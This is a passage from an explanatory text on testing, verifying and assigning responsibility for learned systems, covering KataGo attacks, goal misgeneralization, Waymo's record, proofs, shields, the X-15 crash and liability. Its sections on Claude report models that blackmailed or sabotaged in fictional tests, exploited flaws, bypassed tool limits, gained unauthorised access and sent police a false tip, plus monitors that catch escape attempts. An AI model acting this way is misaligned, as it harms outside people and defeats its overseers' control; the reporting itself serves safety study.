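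A second attacker, trained against the repaired program, exploited a weakness that was harder to fix. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of look-ahead per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps per move.

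The attacker loses to amateur Go players, but its strategy is simple enough for people to learn. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer.

A rule about rings would be harder to write than one about passing, because it would have to define which of countless positions are dangerous. Instead of writing one, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the retrained KataGo.

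Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how attackers trained against each defence performed.

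| Defence | Attack | Defender's look-ahead steps | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on known rings, December 2023 | New kind of ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on known rings, December 2023 | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on known rings, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
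| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences gave some protection. The attacker with the long ring won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 steps instead of 512. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack took little computation. But the protection did not carry over to variations that a human beginner would handle just as easily.

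In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two types of network and cut the known attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 existing games, so the figure doesn't show how their program would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on a position with a ring and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activity differed most clearly in a few channels (sets of related units) in one layer, and retraining on rings altered the same channels. These results greatly narrow the search for the learned fault, but they don't explain why the network misjudges rings or show how to correct the error.

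These win rates overstate the danger in ordinary use, because most learned systems do not face an opponent that can use thousands of hours of computing time to find their weaknesses. They do show that a strong record is little evidence of how a system will perform in the worst case. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before.

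### Aims that matched the reward only in training

A policy can also fail in situations that nobody designed to trick it. In *CoinRun*, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained a policy by rewarding it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When they moved the coin, the character often missed it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

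Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The policy learns an aim that earned the same reward as the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. The reward is correct, unlike in reward hacking. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" both earned 10 points in every training level, so the scores did not favour either, and more practice on the same kind of level would not have helped.

More varied practice does help. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with the coin placed at random within the last fifth of the level, and the resulting policy could find coins anywhere. But designers can vary the coin's position only if they notice that it never changes, and in a more complicated environment they may not know which of many coincidences matter.

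A different training objective may find some of these coincidences automatically. Suppose one training level in 1,000 has its coin in the middle. A policy that always runs to the end averages 9.99 points instead of 10, so training for a high average does little to change it. Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best possible score on a level. Here it is 0 on ordinary levels and 10 on the unusual one, so a method that selects levels with high regret will train the policy on the unusual one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that methods of this kind made the problem rarer but did not eliminate it. They also work only if some unusual levels are available for training.

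### Training on cases like the test

Language models raise the same question about what a policy has learned from its training cases. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents describing a different set of principles, then gave both identical training in good behaviour. The models adopted different values, and no one could have predicted each model's values from the later training alone.

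*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to correct a specific fault. In fictional tests, some models facing replacement or a conflict of goals had blackmailed engineers, sabotaged research or framed people for crimes. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of cases. Its good conduct in conversation had not predicted how it would act in these tests, which let it use software tools. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the misconduct mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations.

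Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But this direct training did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which used other situations.

A very different set of examples, in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked better. Three million tokens of these examples improved results on the original test as much as 85 million tokens of cases resembling that test, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. The misconduct rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

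Most of these experiments used examples instead of rewards, although Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same situations for reinforcement learning. The experiments also studied older models. Even so, training on cases like those in a test can make the test a worse guide to behaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such cases and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison alone would not prove much, but it agrees with the audits.

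### Good averages and odd failures

The overall failure rate can be easy to predict even when individual failures are not. Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis, has published crash data for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 it estimates for average human drivers on comparable streets. If nothing changed, one could expect about 67 injury crashes in the next 100 million miles, though nobody could say where or when they would happen. A total below 50 or above 85 would be surprising.

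Waymo's reduction in injury crashes also varies by city and type of collision. It ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and is 96% for collisions between vehicles at junctions but 48% for rear-end collisions.

Independent research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar overall conclusion. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and counts crashes serious enough to report to the police. The cars had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), but had a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both can be right because the institute used a broader category of crash and its data ended in 2024.

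On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a Californian freeway, according to the Associated Press (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo cars had entered roadworks before, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city that had them (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

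These incidents are consistent with the 82%, because the human benchmark leaves out freeways and a car that enters roadworks without hurting anyone doesn't count as an injury crash. But they do show why a good average can mislead. A machine with such a record may still fail to recognise a closed road, though most people would assume it could, because the two abilities go together in humans. Every car with the same software is also likely to respond alike to the same closure, so a fleet can repeat a mistake in a way that human drivers usually don't.

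Waymo combines networks trained on recorded driving with simulation, detailed maps and checks written in advance, and its researchers have published work that adds reinforcement learning to imitation of human drivers. Because the cars did not learn to drive by trial alone, we cannot tell from the record whether a learned part of the system or a written one sent them into the closure.

### When the setting changes

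Any forecast of a failure rate assumes that future conditions will resemble those in which the data were collected. IDA, an American defence research institute, argues that statistical sampling won't work for autonomous systems because nobody is likely to know how often each condition will occur in use. Holland Michel (2021) similarly argues in *Known Unknowns* that smoke, damage or deception in war can make the data a military system collects differ from the data its developers used, so some failures are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

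Written programs have this problem too. A hand-written procedure that spots roadworks by the colour of the cones would fail if the cones changed colour. But an engineer could read the procedure and see that it depends on colour, whereas a learned policy may depend on something its designers never noticed, like the position of the coin.

A system's setting includes other people and machines, which respond to what it does. Vaid's agents cheated far more often after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat than when they worked alone, although the model was the same. The setting also changed for Go programs once Wang and colleagues published their attack. Other players then used rings to beat several leading programs, including some that the researchers had not trained their attacker against. Those programs' earlier results against humans became a poor forecast of later ones, even where their parameters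 had not changed.

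## Testing and supervising a system whose behaviour was learned

Engineers who check conventional software rely heavily on reading it. For the most critical aircraft software, they must link the code to written requirements and run tests that exercise every decision in the code. These checks reveal little about a neural network. The code that runs one is short and does much the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a handful of tests can exercise all of it. The same code could run a network that flies an aircraft well or one that crashes it, because the network's behaviour depends on its parameters, and nobody can link an individual parameter to a requirement.

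UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) that many people treated access to the code as a robust safeguard. The institute doubted that inspecting code would prevent hidden interactions in systems that optimise themselves.

Engineers can still read the reward, the simulator and any rules written around the policy. For some machines, they can use a readable program instead of a network, as the ControlHarbor experiments showed. To check a learned policy itself, they have to test it, prove something about it, restrict it or translate it.

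### How many clean trials are enough

If a system fails in a share p of its trials, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be only 4.9%, so after such a run an engineer can reject failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the highest failure rate compatible with n clean trials at that confidence level is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

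The last column of the table assumes eight seconds per trial, as with Cully's six-legged robot.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time on one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 40 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2.8 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 278 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 760 years |

A single failure raises the requirement for one in a million from 3 million trials to about 4.7 million.

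Airliner designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that nobody can show by testing that software fails so rarely. One aircraft would have to fly for 342,000 years to complete three billion hours without a failure.

Cars face a lower standard, but showing that they meet it still takes a lot of driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it kills no more often than American drivers do. Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles by June 2026, but the company has changed its software along the way, and a strict count would restart with each version.

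The rule also assumes that the system is tested under the conditions in which it will be used. Wang and colleagues' first attacker lost 1,000 games in a row to the repaired KataGo, so by the rule of three, that attacker's chance of winning a game was below 0.3%. This limit was sound for the first attacker but did not apply to the next one, which won nearly every game.

Testers can reduce the number of trials they need by concentrating on rare dangers. Suppose a tyre bursts in one drive out of 10,000. If a car survives 300 simulated drives that all include a burst, testers can be about 95% confident that at most 1% of bursts end in failure, and so that bursts cause failure in at most one drive in a million. Getting the same evidence from ordinary drives would take about three million of them. In 2023 Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic in a simulator to create dangerous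 situations, which reduced the driving needed by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. This approach depends on knowing how often each danger occurs and simulating it accurately. Tests with burst tyres also can't reveal failures that have other causes.

### Proofs about small controllers

A proof can cover every input, including those nobody would think to test. For example, a tiny network might set a heater's power from the gap g between the desired and actual temperature, where g is between 0 and 4 degrees. It has two internal units, a = max(0, g) and b = max(0, g − 2), and its output in per cent is 20a − 20b. The designer wants to prove that the power never exceeds 40%.

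A quick method works out the range of each unit separately. Here a can be as high as 4 and b as low as 0, so the method can guarantee only that the power is at most 80%. This is too cautious, because a is never 4 when b is 0. An exact method splits the problem into cases. If g is at most 2, then b is 0 and the power is 20g, which is at most 40%. If g is above 2, the power is 20g − 20(g − 2), which is always 40%. This proves, without running a trial, that the power never exceeds 40%.

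A proof about a neural network may have to cover twice as many cases for each unit that can be on or off, so a network with 300 such units could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella proved properties of very small networks. UNIDIR wrote in 2016 that formal proofs about machine learning systems were not possible, which was nearly true. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that rules out most cases without examining them one by one. They applied it to an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, made of 45 networks with 300 internal units each. They proved, for example, that one of the networks always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex also found an input for which another network's advice broke the specification. These networks had learned by copying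 a table of calculated advice, but the method works the same way on a policy that learned from rewards.

Proving that each action is acceptable may not be enough, because a policy's actions affect the situations it meets next. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) explains that small errors can add up until the system fails, even if the policy behaves well at every step. Some verifiers therefore calculate every state that the policy and the machine could reach together, but overly cautious estimates compound. If the calculated range of states grows 5% too wide at each step, it is 131 times too wide after 100 steps, and the proof will probably fail even for a safe policy.

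The main weakness of a proof is that it holds only for the stated property and the supplied model of the machine. A proof that relied on the physics in the Delft team's simulator, for example, would not have covered their drone's fastest lap. Proofs are harder still for systems that use cameras. An engineer can define "near and approaching from the left" with a few numbers, but nobody has a formula for every image that shows a pedestrian.

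### Written limits on a learned policy

Engineers can also restrict what a policy can do without proving that it is safe. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described one such restriction, called a shield, in 2018. The policy proposes actions, and a written rule replaces any that could lead to harm.

Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 3 metres per second, can slow down by 2 metres per second every second, and chooses a new action every half-second. It needs 2.25 metres to stop. If it keeps its speed for one more half-second, it covers another 1.5 metres, so the rule lets it continue only if the nearest obstacle is more than 3.75 metres away. At 5 metres, the rule doesn't restrict the policy. If the robot keeps its speed, it is 3.5 metres from the obstacle half a second later, so the rule applies the brakes and the robot stops 1.25 metres short of it. An engineer can check this rule by hand,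 however complicated the policy is.

The rule depends on an accurate model of the brakes. On a wet floor where the robot slows by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 4.5 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at 1.4 metres per second. An engineer could assume the floor is always wet, but the rule would then step in at 6 metres and slow the robot unnecessarily on dry days. A shield can also hide a flaw in the policy. If it blocks dangerous actions during training without any penalty, the policy gets no low scores for proposing them and may keep proposing them, which becomes dangerous if somebody later removes the shield.

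UNIDIR warns more generally that each added safety device can fail or interact with other parts in ways nobody expected, and that people who trust a backup may take more risks.

### Turning a network into rules

In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published VIPER, a method for turning a trained network into a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. VIPER first records what the network does and fits a tree to the record. It then runs the tree, adds to the record what the network would do in every situation the tree reaches, and fits a new tree, giving extra weight to situations where a mistake would do the most harm. The added situations are needed because a tree that agrees with the network 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of agreeing 100 times in a row, and one wrong move can lead to a situation that isn't in the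 original record.

In a toy version of the video game *Pong*, the tree played as well as the network, and Bastani and colleagues proved that the tree never loses. In a version closer to the original game, the tree again matched the network's score but contained hundreds of questions. Few people could read a tree that large and predict how it would play, although anyone can follow a single path through it.

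The tree is also a different policy from the network. If a company uses the network but shows an inspector the tree, the 1% of cases where they disagree may be the ones the inspector most needs to know about. Using the tree instead of the network avoids this problem, at least when the inputs are a few meaningful numbers, as they were in both games.

### When the trials themselves do harm

All these checks apply to a finished policy, but learning by trial needs failures during training. Outside a simulator, a failure can wreck a robot or injure someone. Researchers call methods for limiting this harm "safe exploration". A penalty for crashing isn't enough, because the learner has to crash before the penalty can change its behaviour.

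One alternative is to start from a setting known to be safe and move outwards. Suppose a drone's controller scores 8 with a gain of 10, any score below 5 means a risk of crashing, and the score changes by at most 1 for each unit of gain. All gains from 7 to 13 must be safe. If the drone tries 13 and scores 9, gains up to 17 must be safe too. Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause tuned a real four-rotor drone in much this way in 2016, using a Gaussian process to estimate the scores of untried settings. The method relies on Rechenberg's condition that similar settings produce similar scores. If the motors suddenly stall at a gain of 12, which the method had counted as safe, the drone falls. The method also can't reach a better setting on the far side of an unsafe range.

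A person can supervise a learning program by blocking its dangerous actions. William Saunders and colleagues tried this in 2017 with Atari video games. A person supervised the learner for about four hours, then a second program, trained on the person's decisions, took over the blocking. This prevented every catastrophe in two games where catastrophes were easy to recognise, but only reduced their number in a third.

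Testing a trained system can do harm, as training can, because both let the system act before anyone knows what it will do. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken actions on real websites that the company had not intended. These actions occurred during evaluations and internal use, not during training.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

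In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and used the form there to send the Philadelphia police a made-up tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the disclosure quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Lists of forbidden acts commonly have gaps like this, and here the gap affected people outside the test.

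Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of runs it had reviewed (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). There is a rate for an earlier test, in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the usual safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

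Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the open internet. Testers can't rely on instructions to isolate a model, so they need to cut the connection and check that it is cut.

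Finding such cases afterwards takes a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a set that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then automatically scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. Reviewing those at a minute each would have taken one person more than 70 working years. The wider search found nothing else as serious.

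According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has since added a program that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In October the company also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works reliably. This makes the tests safer but less like real use, so a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence about how a model will behave on the open web. Copies of real websites would be a compromise, though they would still differ from the real sites.

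### Frozen systems and systems that keep learning

Three million trials without a failure are evidence about one set of parameters. If the system is frozen, that evidence remains valid as long as the conditions of use stay the same. If a robot updates its policy every night, the trials soon apply to a policy it no longer uses. Copies of the robot that learn separately also come to behave differently, so a good record for one is only weak evidence about the others.

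A frozen policy can't relearn if the system is damaged or conditions change. Many companies compromise by letting a copy learn in the background, testing it and then replacing the old version with it. This keeps an approved version in use at all times, but the system can't adapt to anything new until the next release.

### The loss of an X-15

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968, reaching more than 100 kilometres in altitude and nearly seven times the speed of sound. The first two aircraft let the pilot choose the control system's gains. The third had a Honeywell system, the MH-96, that adjusted them in flight.

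Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the MH-96 measured how strongly the controls were moving at about half a cycle per second, the frequency at which instability would first appear. It raised the gains while that movement was weak and lowered them when it became strong. This kept the gains as high as possible without making the aircraft oscillate, so the aircraft was responsive both in thick air and in thin air, where the control surfaces have less effect. Pilots generally rated it as good as the other two or better.

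Engineers wrote the rule that changed the MH-96's gains, as with the self-tuning heating controller, so the system did not learn by trial in the full sense. It is still instructive for continual learning because its parameters changed while a person's life depended on them.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 on its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the times of the main events.

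| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | A B-52 bomber releases the X-15 at about 14 km |
| 10:31:07 | Electrical arcing from an experiment's motor disturbs the aircraft's systems |
| 10:33:25 | Ground control tells Adams that he is a little high but in good shape |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin, upside down and diving |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts to swing the control surfaces back and forth at full speed |
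| 10:34:54 | The aircraft breaks up |

As of 2014, the accident that killed Adams was the only fatal one for the crew of an aircraft or spacecraft with adaptive flight control (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, 2014).

Later investigators disagree about how much the MH-96 was to blame. In 2008 Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated MH-96 could not recover, but a modern adaptive controller with a mathematical guarantee of stability did. They concluded that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller. That conclusion goes too far, because their simulation had no pilot reading faulty instruments and could not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin.

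Barshi and colleagues give a fuller explanation. The manufacturer's specifications for the experiment's motor were missing, and nobody had tested it for high altitude. The motor's arcing upset the flight computer and the controls. Adams then probably misread an instrument that had two modes. He also forgot to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control of the small thrusters that turn the aircraft in thin air. Ground control had clear signs of trouble and could probably have saved the flight by ending the mission early. The MH-96 did not start this chain of events, but its oscillations produced the forces that broke the aircraft apart, and switching it off would probably have prevented them.

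The engineers had known that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. The oscillation had seemed harmless on earlier flights, but by the rule of three, 64 flights without a loss are compatible with a loss rate of almost 5%. Jeb Orr, one of the investigators, told NASA (2015) that designers who relied on simulation alone might have missed the fatal oscillation, which a classical method of calculation reveals.

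The accident also shows how hard it is to supervise an automatic system. UNIDIR lists three conditions that lead to what engineers call automation surprises: a system acts without a direct command, its operators don't fully understand how it behaves in different situations, and it gives them little information about what it is doing. All three seem to have applied to Adams, who had less than a minute to deal with them between reporting the spin and the break-up.

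NASA has continued to use adaptive control in a more limited form. Its Space Launch System, a heavy rocket that first flew in 2022, has a controller with fixed gains. An added adaptive part makes the controller more responsive when the rocket strays too far from its course and less responsive when it detects unwanted oscillation. NASA chose a design simple enough for classical stability analysis, then tested it in 2013 on a fighter jet that imitated the rocket on more than 100 trajectories.

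### Approving a system that will change

Regulators have traditionally approved a fixed product, so a manufacturer that makes an important change has to apply again. Since December 2022, American law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve planned changes to a medical device along with the device. The manufacturer writes a plan that describes the changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. A change that follows the plan needs no new application. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, completed in December 2024, covers updates that people make and those that software makes automatically.

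For instance, a company might plan to retrain its program for detecting collapsed lungs whenever hospitals buy a new type of X-ray scanner. The plan could allow a release only if the new version finds at least 380 of 400 collapsed lungs (95%) in images held back from training. A version that finds 93% of collapsed lungs in the long run would have about a 7% chance of passing by luck. If the company tested twenty such versions, each on fresh images, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one passed. A plan therefore has to limit repeated attempts as well as set a pass mark.

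The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. A provider normally has to repeat the official assessment after a substantial modification. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them in the first assessment. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it learns from later. For example, a lending program that learns only from the loans it grants has no data on whether the people it refused would have repaid. Under a 2026 amendment, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

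Both sets of rules work best when a manufacturer knows what learning will change. They suit a scanner update much better than the agent Sutton wants to build, which would keep learning from whatever it encounters. A provider could instead try to agree limits on the behaviour, such as a shield that never changes, and let the policy vary within them. Regulators would then have to be confident that the limits cover everything that matters.

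The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that finish learning before approval and stay frozen in service. It deals with learning from labelled examples and finding patterns in unlabelled data, but leaves reinforcement learning for later. An aircraft maker therefore can't rely on this guidance alone for a policy learned by trial, even if the policy never changes after approval.

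## Who is responsible for behaviour nobody specified

Approval and testing can't prevent every accident. If a person wrote the rule that caused an injury, a court can ask whether that person was careless, but nobody writes the behaviour a program learns by trial. Samuel traced any apparent intentions of a learning program back to its programmer. In 2004, however, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that programmers may not be responsible for what such a program does, and that perhaps nobody is.

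### Matthias's argument

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, set out the argument in steps. Slightly rearranged, it runs:

1. People are responsible for something only if they have control over it.
2. They have control over a machine only if they can predict what it will do and act on that prediction.
3. The programmers, manufacturers and users of a learning machine may be unable to predict what it will do in normal use.
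4. It is therefore unfair to hold any of them responsible for the damage it causes.

Matthias saw no one else who could be held responsible, so he concluded that there is a "responsibility gap". According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's *Responsibility Before Freedom* (2023), he gave society a choice between banning machines whose behaviour neither manufacturers nor operators can predict and accepting a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. Matthias thought a ban was unrealistic. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, but concluded that it is wrong to use them.

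The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so critics have to reject at least one of them.

### Whether makers can predict what a machine will do

Matthias was writing about machines that change their own rules while in use. The third premise is weaker for frozen systems, which no longer learn once in use, because a company can test the same policy that it sells. The company may also know how often the policy will fail. Waymo, for example, can estimate from its record how many injury crashes its cars will have, so it could hardly claim that the total was unexpected.

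Marino and Tamburrini doubt that guarantees about error rates are enough. They discuss "probably approximately correct" learning, a theory that relates a program's likely error rate to the number of examples it has learned from. In a simple case, the number of examples needed is

n = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where H is the number of rules the program can choose from, ε is the highest acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Suppose a household robot chooses among a million rules for recognising rubbish, one of which is correct. If it picks a rule that fits 1,682 random examples, its maker can be 95% confident that the rule is wrong about no more than 1% of objects. But the theory treats all mistakes alike, whether the robot throws away a newspaper or a passport. It also assumes that the examples came from the same mix of objects that the robot will find at home.

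The third premise is therefore partly right. Makers can often predict how frequently a machine will fail, but may not know how it will fail or how much harm it will do.

### Control without prediction

The second premise is too strong. An engineer can prevent a warehouse robot from colliding with things by giving it a reliable braking rule, without predicting which actions its learned policy will output.

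When a product keeps learning, its manufacturer can usually still change the software. *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* (Izquierdo Grau, 2026) gives this power to correct faults as the crucial reason for making the manufacturer liable. A correction may come too late for the first victim, but a company that knows about a fault and doesn't fix it has much less of an excuse if the fault harms someone else.

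People can also be to blame for taking a risk when they can't predict the outcome. Somebody who drops bricks from a motorway bridge doesn't know which car they will hit. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that knowing about a risk isn't enough, since a traveller who knows that planes sometimes crash isn't responsible for dying in a crash. They are right, but the person on the bridge is to blame because they also impose an unreasonable risk on other people, unlike the traveller, who takes a reasonable risk with their own life. A company can likewise be to blame for releasing a learned system, even if it can't predict exactly what the system will do.

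Responsibility is hardest to assign when a company carefully tests and releases a machine that is safer than the alternatives, but it kills someone anyway. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp would treat such a death as an accident for which nobody is responsible, if the overall risk was tolerable. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than average is still responsible for any wrong they do. The comparison is weak because the employee did something wrong, while the company is assumed to have done nothing wrong, and few philosophers think today's machines can do wrong.

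### Blame and compensation

Marino and Tamburrini reject the first premise as a general rule. They accept that moral blame usually requires control, but point out that the law often makes people pay for damage they didn't control. Parents may have to pay for what their children do, and factory owners for what their workers do. One old justification is that whoever profits from an activity should bear its costs. A robot manufacturer can therefore owe compensation even if nobody who worked there deserves blame.

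This leaves a gap only in moral blame. Some philosophers still find that gap troubling, because people often want to punish someone for a serious harm and may find nobody who deserves it. Compensating the victim's family doesn't satisfy that wish, but the wish alone doesn't justify punishing an innocent engineer.

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that a responsibility gap will exist only if people choose to create one. In her view, a society that decides to use machines nobody understands or controls can still decide that someone must answer for them, for instance by requiring manufacturers to explain what went wrong and make amends. She also warns that treating the gap as inevitable distracts people from designing machines they can control.

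Johnson is right that no technology forces a society to excuse its makers. But Matthias claimed that holding them responsible would be unfair, and a practice can be unfair even when it is established. Johnson's argument is more convincing when a company released a design despite having a more controllable one available, because the company did control that choice.

### Several gaps, or none

In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that people use the term "responsibility gap" for four different problems. The table applies their distinctions to an invented case in which a city uses a learned policy to dispatch ambulances and a patient dies waiting for one.

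| Gap | What is missing in the ambulance case |
|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody deserves blame for the death |
| Moral accountability | Nobody can explain to the family why the ambulance went elsewhere |
| Public accountability | City officials can't justify the policy's decisions to voters |
| Active responsibility | Nobody saw it as their job to prevent such deaths |

Compensation closes none of these gaps, but the city could address the last one by putting a named official in charge of reviewing delays. This would not make the policy any more predictable.

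Other philosophers deny that there is a special problem. According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, Sebastian Köhler compares learning machines to trained dogs, whose owners are responsible for how they use them, and thinks we can treat the hard cases as accidents. Peter Königs finds it unclear when responsibility gaps occur and why they would matter morally.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would hold users responsible. In their view, a machine has no right to act freely, so it acts under a right lent by its user, who accepts responsibility in advance. They expect this to encourage companies to make safer machines, presumably because users would avoid dangerous ones. But the passenger in a driverless taxi knows far less about its faults than the company that trained it, and can do far less about them.

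### Pricing programs that learned to collude

A court can award compensation for an injury without finding anybody at fault. Price-fixing is a harder case, because the offence depends on what people agreed to do.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which two companies sold similar products and each used its own learning program to set its price. Each program chose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. At the competitive level, neither company could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly level maximised their combined profit.

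The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimated long-term profits. There were 225 possible pairs of prices in the previous round and 15 prices to choose from next, so each table had 3,375 entries. After each round, a program updated the entry for the price it had just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

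In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and δ, the weight given to the future, was 0.95. For example, if the old estimate was 5.00, the profit was 0.30 and the best estimate for the next situation was 5.60, the new estimate would be 5.09. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the one with the highest estimate. They could not communicate, knew nothing about the market beforehand and received only their own profits as reward.

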